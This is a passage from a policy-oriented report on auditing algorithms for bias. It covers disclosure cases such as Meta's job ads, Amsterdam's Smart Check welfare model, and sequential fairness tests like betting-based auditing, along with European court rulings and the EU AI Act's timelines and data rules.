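Global Witness found similar patterns in other countries, including the Netherlands and France, and in 2023 it reported them to official bodies with the help of women's rights organisations. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had discriminated by sex in the way it showed job advertisements to Dutch users. The institute held that Meta should have monitored its algorithm and adjusted it to prevent this. In October 2025 France's equality regulator, the Défenseur des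 droits, called the system indirect discrimination and asked Meta to report within three months on what it would do. Meta said it disagreed with the French decision.

The rulings are real gains for the complainants. The testers had only percentages, from which two public bodies found discrimination without first obtaining an explanation of the algorithm. But neither body can fine Meta or order it to change anything, so the rulings don't show whether Facebook now distributes job advertisements differently. Repeating the tests to find out would cost little.

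In the United States, Meta did change its system. Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues had run comparable tests for *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), in which the audience was 85% women for advertisements for supermarket cashier jobs and 90% men for those for lumber jobs. The federal government had also been investigating Facebook's housing advertisements, and in 2022 the Justice Department sued. Meta settled the same day and agreed to build what it calls a variance reduction system.

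Once enough people have seen an advertisement, Meta's system compares the mix of men and women who saw it with the mix among everyone eligible to see it. It does the same for estimated race. If either mix differs, the system adjusts who sees the advertisement next. The settlement, which a court could enforce, set numerical targets for housing advertisements and appointed an outside reviewer to check that Meta met them. Meta said it would extend the system to job and credit advertisements in the United States.

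So when the European bodies ruled, Meta already had a tool for reducing this kind of gap. The American government had the power to take the company to court over such a gap, which the European bodies lacked.

### Which conditions seem to matter?

Advocates of disclosure often propose four conditions for it to work: a measure that people can compare over time or between organisations, a named party, an audience with power, and a cost for doing nothing. Every case in the following table has a named party, so that condition cannot explain why the results differ. The others vary:

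| Case | Comparable measure of bias | Audience with power | Cost of doing nothing | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, UK and Dutch registers | No | Legislators, but mostly without a decision to make | Little or none | More entries, no known correction of a biased tool |
| *Gender Shades*, companies named in 2018 | Yes | Customers and the press | Bad publicity, perhaps lost sales | Much lower error rates |
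| Facebook advertisements, Netherlands and France | Yes | Equality bodies that cannot fine | Bad publicity | Findings of discrimination |
| Facebook advertisements, United States | Yes | The Justice Department and a court | A lawsuit | A new delivery system |
| DUO's fraud profile | Not at first | The minister, later the courts | Annulled decisions | The profile stopped, and the ministry promised to reverse fines |

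A comparable measure helps people check whether anything has improved, but it isn't always needed to start a change. The Dutch minister halted DUO's profile because of a count by lawyers, even though the count could not prove bias. A comparable measure also isn't enough by itself. Employers in New York City publish impact ratios under Local Law 144, but the law imposes no consequences for a bad ratio.

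Legal power was decisive in getting Facebook to change in the United States, but *Gender Shades* apparently succeeded without it. A likely reason is that the face analysis companies had little to lose by fixing the fault, since a more accurate product is easier to sell. Facebook earns money by showing advertisements to the people most likely to respond, and a correction may make its advertisements less effective. The proposed conditions leave out this cost of changing. Disclosure can probably succeed with fairly weak pressure if the repair is cheap or profitable, but it needs a regulator or a court if the bias earns the organisation money.

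The Comptroller's audits of New York City could recommend changes but not compel them. Three years after the first audit, the city had partially implemented all three recommendations, Smart Cities Dive reports. It had a steering committee, preliminary guidance on generative AI and the beginnings of a risk assessment process. It had not finished setting rules for approving tools or procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias.

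Five cases cannot prove any of this. They are also famous, partly because something happened afterwards, and people who propose conditions for successful disclosure tend to have cases like these in mind. A fairer test would follow many published findings, including those that everybody ignored.

### Can publication protect a biased system?

Some critics fear that disclosure can make matters worse by giving a system undeserved credit. The German Marshall Fund calls this "audit-washing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies advertise trivial environmental improvements. An inadequate audit can deflect attention from a harm or even excuse it.

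In January 2021, HireVue issued a press release quoting its hired auditor, ORCAA, as saying that HireVue's predictions "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The audit had examined one hiring test for people early in their careers, mainly by interviewing employees, customers and job candidates. ORCAA did not look at the code or the training data, although HireVue told The Markup that it had not limited the auditor's access. HireVue added that its press release had specified the audit's narrow scope and that it had chosen a representative case together with ORCAA.

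HireVue used an audit as publicity, but the attempt partly backfired. Three technology publications accused the company of misrepresenting the audit. They could do so because readers who accepted a nondisclosure agreement could obtain the report and compare it with the press release. HireVue also removed video from its assessments around that time, so the episode involved some real change.

The pymetrics audit is stronger evidence of false reassurance, because people assumed it covered more than it did even though no one had misquoted it.

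Facebook's civil rights audit failed differently. The report was too critical to be mistaken for an endorsement, but the company could still point to having commissioned it. Rashad Robinson of the campaign group Color of Change called the recommendations "a road map without a vehicle" unless Facebook acted on them. When the former employee Frances Haugen released internal documents in 2021, critics raised many of the same failings again.

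Penalising companies for bad results can also discourage them from looking for problems. Cathy O'Neil, who founded ORCAA, told The Markup that the most common reason for losing a potential client was advice from the client's lawyers. They feared that the company would lose "plausible deniability" if an audit found a problem it could not fix. Verma and colleagues note that when companies do audit themselves, outsiders rarely see the findings. A penalty for biased results therefore works much better if audits are compulsory, because the companies with most to hide have the best reason to avoid optional ones.

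Registers could also shield biased tools from criticism, especially if governments judge the registers by how much the public trusts the algorithms listed. In March 2026 the Government Digital Service evaluated how well the British records increase public understanding of the government's algorithms and trust in them. A record without error rates could raise trust in a biased tool as easily as in a fair one. A better test would be to count the tools that departments corrected, restricted or withdrew after someone had read their records.

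## Why must audits be repeated, and what must be recorded between them?

An audit report describes a system as it was on the day of the test, so an accurate report can later become misleading. Suppose an auditor examines Harbour Credit in January and correctly reports that it approves 60% of men and 42% of women, an impact ratio of 0.70. By December that ratio could be wrong for any of four reasons, only one of which is a change to the model.

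### What makes an audit go out of date?

The applicants may change. In January, one in ten of the women who apply is a dental hygienist. Harbour approves 15% of the hygienists and 45% of the other women, or 42% of women overall. In spring it starts advertising at dental conferences, and hygienists rise to three in ten of the women who apply. The same model now approves only 36% of women, and the ratio falls to 0.60.

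Harbour may also become more cautious and raise the cut-off. It might then approve 30% of men and 15% of women, a ratio of 0.50, although everyone gets the same score as before.

Harbour may also put the tool to a new use, such as setting credit card limits. The January audit covered car loans, so it contains nothing about the people who apply for cards or how a low score affects them.

The remaining reason to repeat an audit is that the model may be updated, possibly without the user's knowledge. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, studies companies that use one language model to grade the work of another, and notes that the grading model's supplier can change it without announcing it. A lender that rents its scoring model would be in the same position.

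Each change leaves a trace only if somebody keeps the right record:

| Change | Record that would reveal it | What the next auditor could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Different applicants | A log of every decision, with its date, inputs, score and result, and the applicant's group where the law allows | Compare the mix of applicants before and after |
| Updated model | The version number behind each decision, and a copy of every version | Run the old and new versions on the same applications |
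| New cut-off | The cut-off in force on each date | Recalculate the impact ratio at each cut-off |
| New use | The date of first use for each purpose | Check whether the last audit covered that purpose |

A version number entered by hand may stay the same when the model changes. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's file, is a safer record because it changes if any part of the file does. New York's published audits recorded far less, and most omitted even the date of first use.

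### Which biases did Amsterdam find in Smart Check?

Amsterdam's welfare department repeatedly tested one of its models, Smart Check, for bias, and the results changed direction. The city began designing the model in 2019 to pick out welfare applications for investigators to examine. The fullest technical account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. MIT Technology Review's article, republished by the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), covers the people involved.

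Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that mostly adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff could see which inputs had raised a score. It used 15 inputs, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file, but not gender, nationality or age. The developers trained it on 3,400 earlier investigations. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes.

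The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It therefore measured the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other measures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
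| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch citizens by the first three measures and on Dutch citizens by the last. A second auditor could have reached the opposite verdict on an unchanged model by choosing a different measure, so the file needs to record which measure the first auditor used and why.

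To test the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also tested its caseworkers' choices, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, while the model did the opposite.

The city corrected only the bias by nationality. It used reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, the developers gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among cases that had not deserved it, they did the reverse. This weakened the link in the training data between having a non-Western nationality and deserving investigation, and the gap almost disappeared when the developers repeated the test.

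The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 new applications in a live pilot in mid-2023:

| Stage | Wrongly flagged more often, by nationality | Wrongly flagged more often, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, old applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% (non-Western, almost twice as often) | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, old applications | Almost no difference | Men, as before |
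| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The new applicants may have differed from the old ones, the correction may have gone too far, or the reversal may have been due to chance. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the z-test would give 1.4, well short of significance. If the rates had been 20% and 24.4%, z would be 2.1. The women's rate is 22% higher than the men's in both cases, so that percentage alone is not enough to tell whether the difference is significant.

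The accounts of the pilot disagree about how well the model worked. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

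This is hard to settle partly because there is no record of whom caseworkers would have picked without the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' initial screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. MIT Technology Review, however, writes that a human reviewed each application at the same time. The city's entry in the national register describes staff checking cases the model had flagged. Those checks would not show whom staff would have picked by themselves.

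In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed the following April.

### What did openness add to the repeated tests?

Amsterdam discovered the reversal by repeating its tests. The last test before the pilot had shown that the bias by nationality was almost gone. If the city had relied on that result, it would not have known that the model treated people differently in the pilot.

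The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the public entry for Smart Check, still gives the earlier result, that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. Its description does not mention that the live results were different. The entry was last changed in September 2025, two years after the pilot ended, and it marks the model as out of use but leaves the start date blank.

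Openness let people raise questions that the city had not asked. The Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected to inputs such as year of birth, and the developers removed them. Lighthouse Reports found that the model wrongly flagged parents more often and that the reweighting had made this worse. The city's spokesperson acknowledged that its own bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. Repeating that analysis every month would not have revealed the problem.

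Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes the journalists' method. The city answered their records request at once with the model and its documentation, but privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' data. The journalists therefore sent their tests to the city, which ran them on the real records and returned only totals. They had to trust the city's figures, though they saw no sign that anyone had adjusted them.

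Even this unusually open city had not kept all the records an auditor needs. When it reran part of its analysis, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test cases. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the conclusions were much the same. These were failures of record-keeping rather than secrecy, and a saved list of the test cases would have prevented the first.

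Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to test and refine the model, but Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought no amount of testing would justify it. De Zwart had warned that reweighting by nationality could leave bias against narrower groups, such as women with a migration background. In March 2022, the Participation Council had called for an end to the work, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

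Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping it meant returning to caseworkers whose choices the city had also found to be biased. His objection is fair, because the city tested the model at every stage and abandoned it, but by June 2025 had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the process that remained. Critics such as de Zwart could reply that this is a reason to audit the caseworkers, not to bring back the model. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the city failed to develop an algorithm that was fair beyond doubt.

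### Can an auditor approve updates in advance?

A full audit can take months, so an owner that updates its model often may never have an up-to-date audit. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, ask whether an auditor can approve a range of future models at once. In their theory, the owner tells the auditor which models it may switch to. The auditor has a sample of the current model's decisions but doesn't know how that model works. The auditor then tries to find models within the permitted range that have the same gap between groups as the current model. At Harbour, that gap is 18 percentage points.

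In a weak audit, the auditor looks for one permitted model whose gap matches as closely as possible. In a strong audit, the auditor has to find all the models that match and no others. The owner could then switch to any of the matching models.

If Harbour names 20 possible versions, the auditor can run each one on the same sample of applicants, calculate its gap and keep those within, say, one point of 18. Ajarra and Basu prove that both kinds of audit are possible for any finite list, given a large enough sample. The required sample grows slowly as the list gets longer. In their formula for a weak audit with a 5% chance of failure, going from 100 permitted models to 10,000 increases the sample by only about half. Halving the tolerated error, by contrast, quadruples it.

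Harbour might instead name a whole type of model, such as any rule that adds up weighted inputs, which covers infinitely many versions. A weak audit is still possible if the type has limited flexibility, which Ajarra and Basu measure by the different group gaps that its models can produce. For example, there are eight ways to approve or refuse two women and one man, but these produce only five different gaps between women's and men's approval rates. Approving everyone and approving no one both give a gap of zero. An auditor who cares only about the gap doesn't need to tell such cases apart, so measuring the gap is simpler than reconstructing the model.

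Certification fails if the permitted type of model is so flexible that it can fit any pattern of decisions for any number of applicants. Two such models could agree on everyone in the auditor's sample but disagree on everyone else, so no finite sample would be enough. Strong audits are difficult even for less flexible types, because the auditor would have to find every acceptable model among infinitely many. Ajarra and Basu instead draw models at random and estimate what share is acceptable.

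An older proposal by Tom Yan and Chicheng Zhang would require the owner to keep the model's answers unchanged on the cases the auditor had examined. Ajarra and Basu object that those answers would determine almost the whole model, leaving little room for a useful update.

They tested their method on data about criminal defendants and students, replacing a simpler model with a neural network or a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees). With 1,000 cases, they report errors of 2.3 and 0.8 percentage points in the estimated gap. Both exceed the half-point tolerance the paper says it meets, so a regulator should not yet rely on the method for fine distinctions.

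This kind of approval would also allow a bad gap to persist, because Harbour could replace a model that has an 18-point gap with another that has the same gap. The approval also does not cover a change in applicants. In Amsterdam, the bias reversed after the city had apparently settled on its model, so approving a range of updates would not have helped.

### Is a yearly audit often enough?

A yearly audit can leave a new bias unnoticed for up to twelve months, which is longer than Smart Check's whole pilot. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says people can only really determine discrimination once it has occurred. If so, the number of people it affects depends partly on how soon someone checks for it.

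A continuous monitor recalculates a chosen figure as decisions arrive. It can catch a change within weeks, but it needs a steady supply of group labels and somebody to respond to its alarms. It also covers only what its designers thought to include. A monitor for nationality and sex would have missed Smart Check's bias against parents, whereas an annual auditor could have asked which groups nobody had tested. It is sensible to use both, and to bring the next audit forward when the monitor raises an alarm.

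Some measures also take longer to monitor than others. Harbour knows at once whether it has approved a loan, but learns only months or years later whether the borrower repaid it. It can therefore react much faster to changes in approval rates than to changes in how often it makes mistakes.

### Why do repeated checks raise false alarms?

False alarms become more likely when a monitor simply repeats the z-test, which an auditor would normally use once. Even with no real gap, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so if Harbour tests a fresh batch of decisions every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With weekly batches, it is 93%.

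The chance of a false alarm rises more slowly over repeated tests if auditors add the new decisions to the old ones before each test, because successive results then resemble each other. It still reaches about 19% after ten equally spaced tests, and it keeps rising. In Li's experiments on language models, rerunning a z-test on the latest observations each time a new one arrived raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

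Sequential tests allow an auditor to look after every decision and stop at any time. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe one in which an imaginary gambler bets that a system is unfair. The gambler starts with $1. In each round the auditor takes one man's application and one woman's, and the gambler stakes part of the money on the man doing better. With a stake of one fifth, the money is multiplied by:

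1 + 0.2 × (man's result − woman's result)

Here an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. The first few rounds might go like this:

| Round | Man | Woman | Gambler's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved | Refused | $1.20 |
| 2 | Approved | Approved | $1.20 |
| 3 | Refused | Approved | $0.96 |
| 4 | Approved | Refused | $1.15 |

If Harbour approved men and women at the same rate, the bets would be fair, and the gambler's average holding would stay at $1 however long the game lasted. Because the money can never fall below zero, it can reach $20 in at most one game in twenty; otherwise the average would exceed $1. The auditor therefore raises the alarm at $20, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the entire game, however often the auditor checks.

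With Harbour's actual approval rates of 60% and 42%, the gambler's money would typically grow by about 2.6% a round and pass $20 after roughly 115 pairs. Halving the gap between the rates would roughly quadruple the wait. Chugg and colleagues also let the gambler use earlier rounds to decide how much to bet and on which group, provided that each bet is fixed before the next result is known.

The researchers compared this betting test with ordinary tests on credit, census and insurance data. Repeating an ordinary test without adjustment was occasionally faster, but only with false alarm rates above 50%. Making each successive test stricter reduced false alarms but usually made detection slower than with the betting test. When they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds, the betting test still detected the change and kept its false alarms within the limit. It is not guaranteed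 to catch a gap that opens briefly and then closes.

### What should count as an alarm?

No lender's approval rates are exactly equal across groups, so a test for any gap will eventually flag every lender, given enough decisions. Chugg and colleagues therefore offer a version that ignores gaps below a chosen tolerance. It can accumulate evidence that the gap is too large, but the absence of a flag does not prove that the gap is acceptable.

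*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) presents a test that can also end with a finding of compliance. The auditor keeps comparing how well the results fit a gap within the tolerance and a gap above it, and stops when one fits sufficiently better. If the true gap is close to the tolerance, the auditor may run out of queries before reaching either verdict. Seeing the model's scores as well as its decisions shortened some audits but often helped little in these close cases. The test also lacks the betting method's exact guarantee against false alarms, so an auditor choosing between the two has to weigh that guarantee against the possibility of a finding of compliance.

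A monitor may show a running estimate with a margin of error instead of a verdict. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes margins that hold for all times at once from weaker ones that hold only for each time separately. Someone who checks the monitor every day and acts on the worst reading needs the first kind. Either kind describes only the past unless the designer makes assumptions about how applicants and the system will change (*Algorithmic Fairness*, 2025).

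Another method adds up small excesses, so that a slow drift eventually triggers an alarm. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) uses it to check whether a corrected bias returns. Each time the gap exceeds 0.11, the monitor adds the excess to a running total and sounds an alarm when the total passes 0.10. If Harbour's gap were 0.15 every month, the total would rise by 0.04 a month and trigger the alarm in the third month.

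The monitor was tested only on simulated drift, and its threshold can miss a substantial relapse. If a correction cuts a gap from 0.15 to 0.02 and 60% of that reduction is later lost, the gap rises to 0.098, almost five times the corrected figure, but the monitor would not react. A second threshold based on the corrected model's gap would catch this.

After an alarm, someone has to find out whether the model or the applicants changed. Li's method for language models may offer a way to do this with little extra work. Li regularly has the current grading model rescore a fixed set of examples that people have already graded. Because the examples stay the same, a change in their scores points to a change in the grader. The method detected a switch to a different model version in all 60 runs.

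Harbour could do the same with 1,000 old applications, rerunning them every night and storing the scores. If the scores changed, the model would have changed, even if its version number had not. If the scores stayed the same while women's approval rate fell, the auditor would check the cut-off and the decision log.

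## What do courts and laws require when a decision cannot be checked?

A complete decision log helps only the people who may read it. In three European cases between 2020 and 2025, judges had to decide what follows when the people affected by a system cannot examine it. None of the three courts found that a system was biased:

| Case | What was hidden | Who needed to see it | What the court held |
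|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI, Netherlands | The risk model, its warning signs and the data it used | The people it scored, and the court | The rules behind the system did not bind the people the claimants represented |
| Bridges, United Kingdom | The make-up of the software's training data, and who had walked past the cameras | The police | The police had breached their equality duty |
| Dun & Bradstreet Austria, EU | How a credit agency reached a score | The customer it scored | She had a right to an explanation, and any trade secrets had to go to a regulator or court |

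### Why did a Dutch court reject a model it had not seen?

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, was a Dutch government system that looked for possible benefit and tax fraud. It combined records from municipalities, the tax authority and benefit agencies, and the law let it draw on 17 broad categories of data. A risk model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer signs. If someone's total passed a cut-off, analysts could issue a risk report, which the government could store for two years without telling the person.

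A coalition of civil society groups sued the State over SyRI, which the groups described as a self-learning dragnet. The State described it as a simple decision tree that looked for discrepancies between records. In *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020), The Hague District Court wrote that it could not assess the State's description because the State had not disclosed the model or the warning signs, even to the court. The State's reason was that people who knew the warning signs could change their behaviour to avoid them.

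The judges decided the case under the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, which a government may restrict only as far as is necessary and proportionate. They accepted that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to link records, and that risk profiles could be lawful. But they saw a risk that SyRI would make connections based on bias, for instance against people with low incomes or a migration background. The State had used it only in what it called problem districts.

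The State answered that inspectors had validated the model and that staff removed false positives by hand. The judges could not check the validation, and the method for the final selection was also secret. They therefore could not tell whether these safeguards dealt with the risk of discrimination, and they counted that uncertainty against the State. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal, so the judgment is final.

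The ruling does not oblige governments to publish their models. The court refused to order disclosure of SyRI's model and pointed the claimants to a separate administrative procedure. It objected to secrecy without "further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight". It also criticised the fact that nobody independent reviewed whether the data were necessary before each project, since the only advisory body consisted of agencies with an interest in catching fraud. The court might have been more willing to accept a secret model that an independent auditor had examined in full, though it did not say what would have been enough.

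The reasoning applies to systems that nobody can verify, and these are not necessarily the biased ones. DUO's profile turned out to discriminate, but the same objection would have been weak against it because its main criteria were public and simple.

### What must the police find out about software they buy?

South Wales Police used cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Edward Bridges objected, arguing that the police had never properly checked the software for bias. He did not claim that it was biased. The public sector equality duty requires British public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. *Proving algorithmic discrimination* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) describes the underlying problem as deciding whether the government or the affected person has to test an algorithm and prove what it does.

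A lower court had put most of the burden on Bridges, finding "an air of unreality" in his complaint because nobody had shown that the software was biased. The Court of Appeal rejected that reasoning in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020). The public sector equality duty exists to make an authority look for information it might otherwise miss, so a lack of evidence could not excuse the failure to look.

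The police did have some figures. One of their officers had reviewed 290 alerts:

| | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 18 | 84 | 82% |

The officer concluded that he had seen no bias by sex or ethnicity. He noted that many of the false alerts for women involved just two people on the watchlist, whose features were so generic that they matched many faces. As for ethnicity, 98.5% of the false alerts concerned people the police classed as white north European.

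These percentages cannot show whether the software misidentifies one group more often than another, because each group's false alert rate depends on how many of its members walked past the cameras. About 205 of the 208 false alerts concerned white north Europeans, and three concerned other people. If 100,000 white north Europeans and 1,000 others passed, the rates were about 0.2% and 0.3%, so the others had the higher rate. If 3,000 others passed, their rate was 0.1%, which was the lower of the two. The police could not know how many people from each group had passed because, to protect privacy, the system deleted the data of almost everyone who triggered no alert.

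The judges accepted that the police could not recover this information, but held that the software might still be biased and needed testing. The maker would not reveal what its training data contained, citing commercial sensitivity. One of its managers said that the data had roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that nobody could rule out bias without a thorough evaluation of the training data.

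Jain asked for more than a test of bias requires. *Gender Shades* measured the error rates of commercial face analysis without any training data, and the police could have run a similar test on volunteers. The Court of Appeal asked for something closer to such a test. It faulted the police because they had never tried to satisfy themselves, "either directly or by way of independent verification", that the software had no unacceptable bias. The maker's wish for secrecy might be understandable, but the police could not hand their duty over to a supplier. It was also not enough that officers checked each match before stopping anyone, since people misidentify faces too.

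The duty is ongoing, so a single check before launch does not satisfy it, and it applies to trials as well as permanent systems. It governs only how a public body reaches a decision. If the police had tested the software, found a gap and considered it rigorously, the equality duty would have let them decide how much weight to give it, although other discrimination laws would still have applied. The court declared that the police had broken the law, partly on separate privacy grounds, but did not order them to stop using the cameras. Private companies mostly have no such duty, so a British bank could not lose a case like this one for failing to test its software.

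### What must a company tell someone it has scored?

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, by automated means, as not creditworthy enough. When she asked how it had reached this result, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the decision.

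An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in 2019, but the agency gave her no further information. A court in Vienna that had to enforce the ruling appointed an expert to work out what she needed. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers. With these, CK could have checked whether the agency had applied the same rule to her as to everyone else.

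The Vienna court then asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, required. The Court of Justice confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough. A company must still give an explanation when its model is complicated. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result.

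The judges did not adopt the expert's list. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. A court that has this information can also check whether the explanation is true. The judges held that EU law does not allow Austria's rule, which normally refused access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

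EU law gives applicants more information than American credit law does. In the US, Harbour Credit can tell Ana Reyes that "length of residence" counted against her without telling her how. In the EU, it would probably have to say whether a longer or shorter residence would have helped. But the EU right applies only to decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect someone. It is also a poor tool for finding bias, because a truthful explanation can leave out a proxy for a protected trait. Other people's scores might reveal a gap between groups, but at most the judge would see them.

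### How will the AI Act connect records with explanations?

CK's case reached the Court of Justice's judgment more than five years after she had first won in Austria. The EU's AI Act is meant to create the evidence before there is a dispute. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, a category that includes most software for hiring, credit scoring and deciding on public benefits. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the law's text with the latest changes marked. Five of its requirements matter most for bias:

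| Requirement | What it produces | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias checks on data | An examination of the training and test data for likely biases, and steps to correct them | The developer, and regulators |
| Technical documentation | An account of how the developer built and tested the system | Regulators, and outside assessors where the law requires one |
| Logging | An automatic record of events while the system runs | The developer, the organisation using the system, and regulators |
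| Instructions for use | The system's accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups | The organisation using the system and, for most systems, the public |
| Explanation of a decision | The system's role in the decision, and the decision's main elements | The person affected |

Suppose Harbour bought its model from a developer and opened a branch in Rotterdam. The developer would check its data for bias, record what it found and write instructions for Harbour. Harbour would keep the logs, and Reyes could ask for an explanation. If she complained to the regulator, it could compare the instructions, documentation and logs to see whether the model behaved as the developer had promised. But the logs need not contain anyone's sex or ethnic origin, so they might not be enough to calculate an impact ratio.

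An outside auditor with no contract gets little of this. A newspaper, for example, could read the model's entry in a public EU database, which includes the instructions for use unless the system is for policing, migration or border control. If those instructions give error rates by group, the newspaper can try to test them. But it has no right to see the documentation, logs or data, or to query the model. An auditor hired by Harbour would get whatever access the contract allows.

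Equality bodies are in a better position. Under the amended Act, national authorities that enforce rights such as non-discrimination can ask the regulator for any documents created under the Act that they need for their work. If necessary, the regulator must get the documents from the developer or user without undue delay. If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone's rights were infringed, the body can ask the regulator to organise a technical test of the system. The Dutch institute that ruled against Meta had to rely on percentages from a campaign group's advertisements, but such a body could see much more in a future case about hiring software.

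Before a high-risk system goes on sale, someone must confirm that it meets the rules. Among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can require an outside assessor. Developers of hiring and credit software assess their own systems. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form for their technical documentation, which could leave a later auditor with less to examine.

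The EU's AI Act deals with companies that exempt themselves better than New York City's law on hiring software does. In New York, an employer that decides its tool is not covered publishes nothing. Under the Act, a developer whose system falls under a listed use, but who considers it too harmless to count as high-risk, must still register it and document the reasoning, which regulators can ask to see. Outsiders can therefore find at least some of the developers who have exempted themselves, though not those who decide that their systems have nothing to do with the listed uses.

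### When will these requirements apply?

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, a date that many older guides still give. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities in time. It came into force on July 27, 2026, and set these dates:

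| Systems | Start of the high-risk rules |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in their design |

The last row may matter more than the delay. A developer that sells a single copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design stays the same. If the developer later discovers a bias in the tool, it might hesitate to fix it, because a big enough design change would make all of those rules apply. It is unclear from the text whether retraining a model on new data counts as such a change.

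The right to an explanation formally began to apply on August 2, 2026, a date the Omnibus did not change. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027, so the right will probably have little effect before then. Applicants can meanwhile rely on the GDPR, as CK did.

### May an auditor use data on race or religion?

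DUO's auditors could not measure bias for months because nobody had given them data on students' origins. The GDPR restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex, age and nationality are not among them, so an auditor could compare Harbour's approval rates for men and women under the ordinary privacy rules.

The original AI Act allowed developers of high-risk systems to use special categories of data to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this permission to the organisations that use such systems, and to developers and users of all other AI. The European Union gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits. The European Commission wanted to relax the test for using this data from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but lawmakers kept the stricter wording, according to Lewis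 Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The EU's data protection authorities had recommended in January that the stricter wording stay, the National Law Review reported.

Anyone who relies on the permission has to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit re-use and protect the data, for example by replacing names with codes.
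- Only authorised people can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
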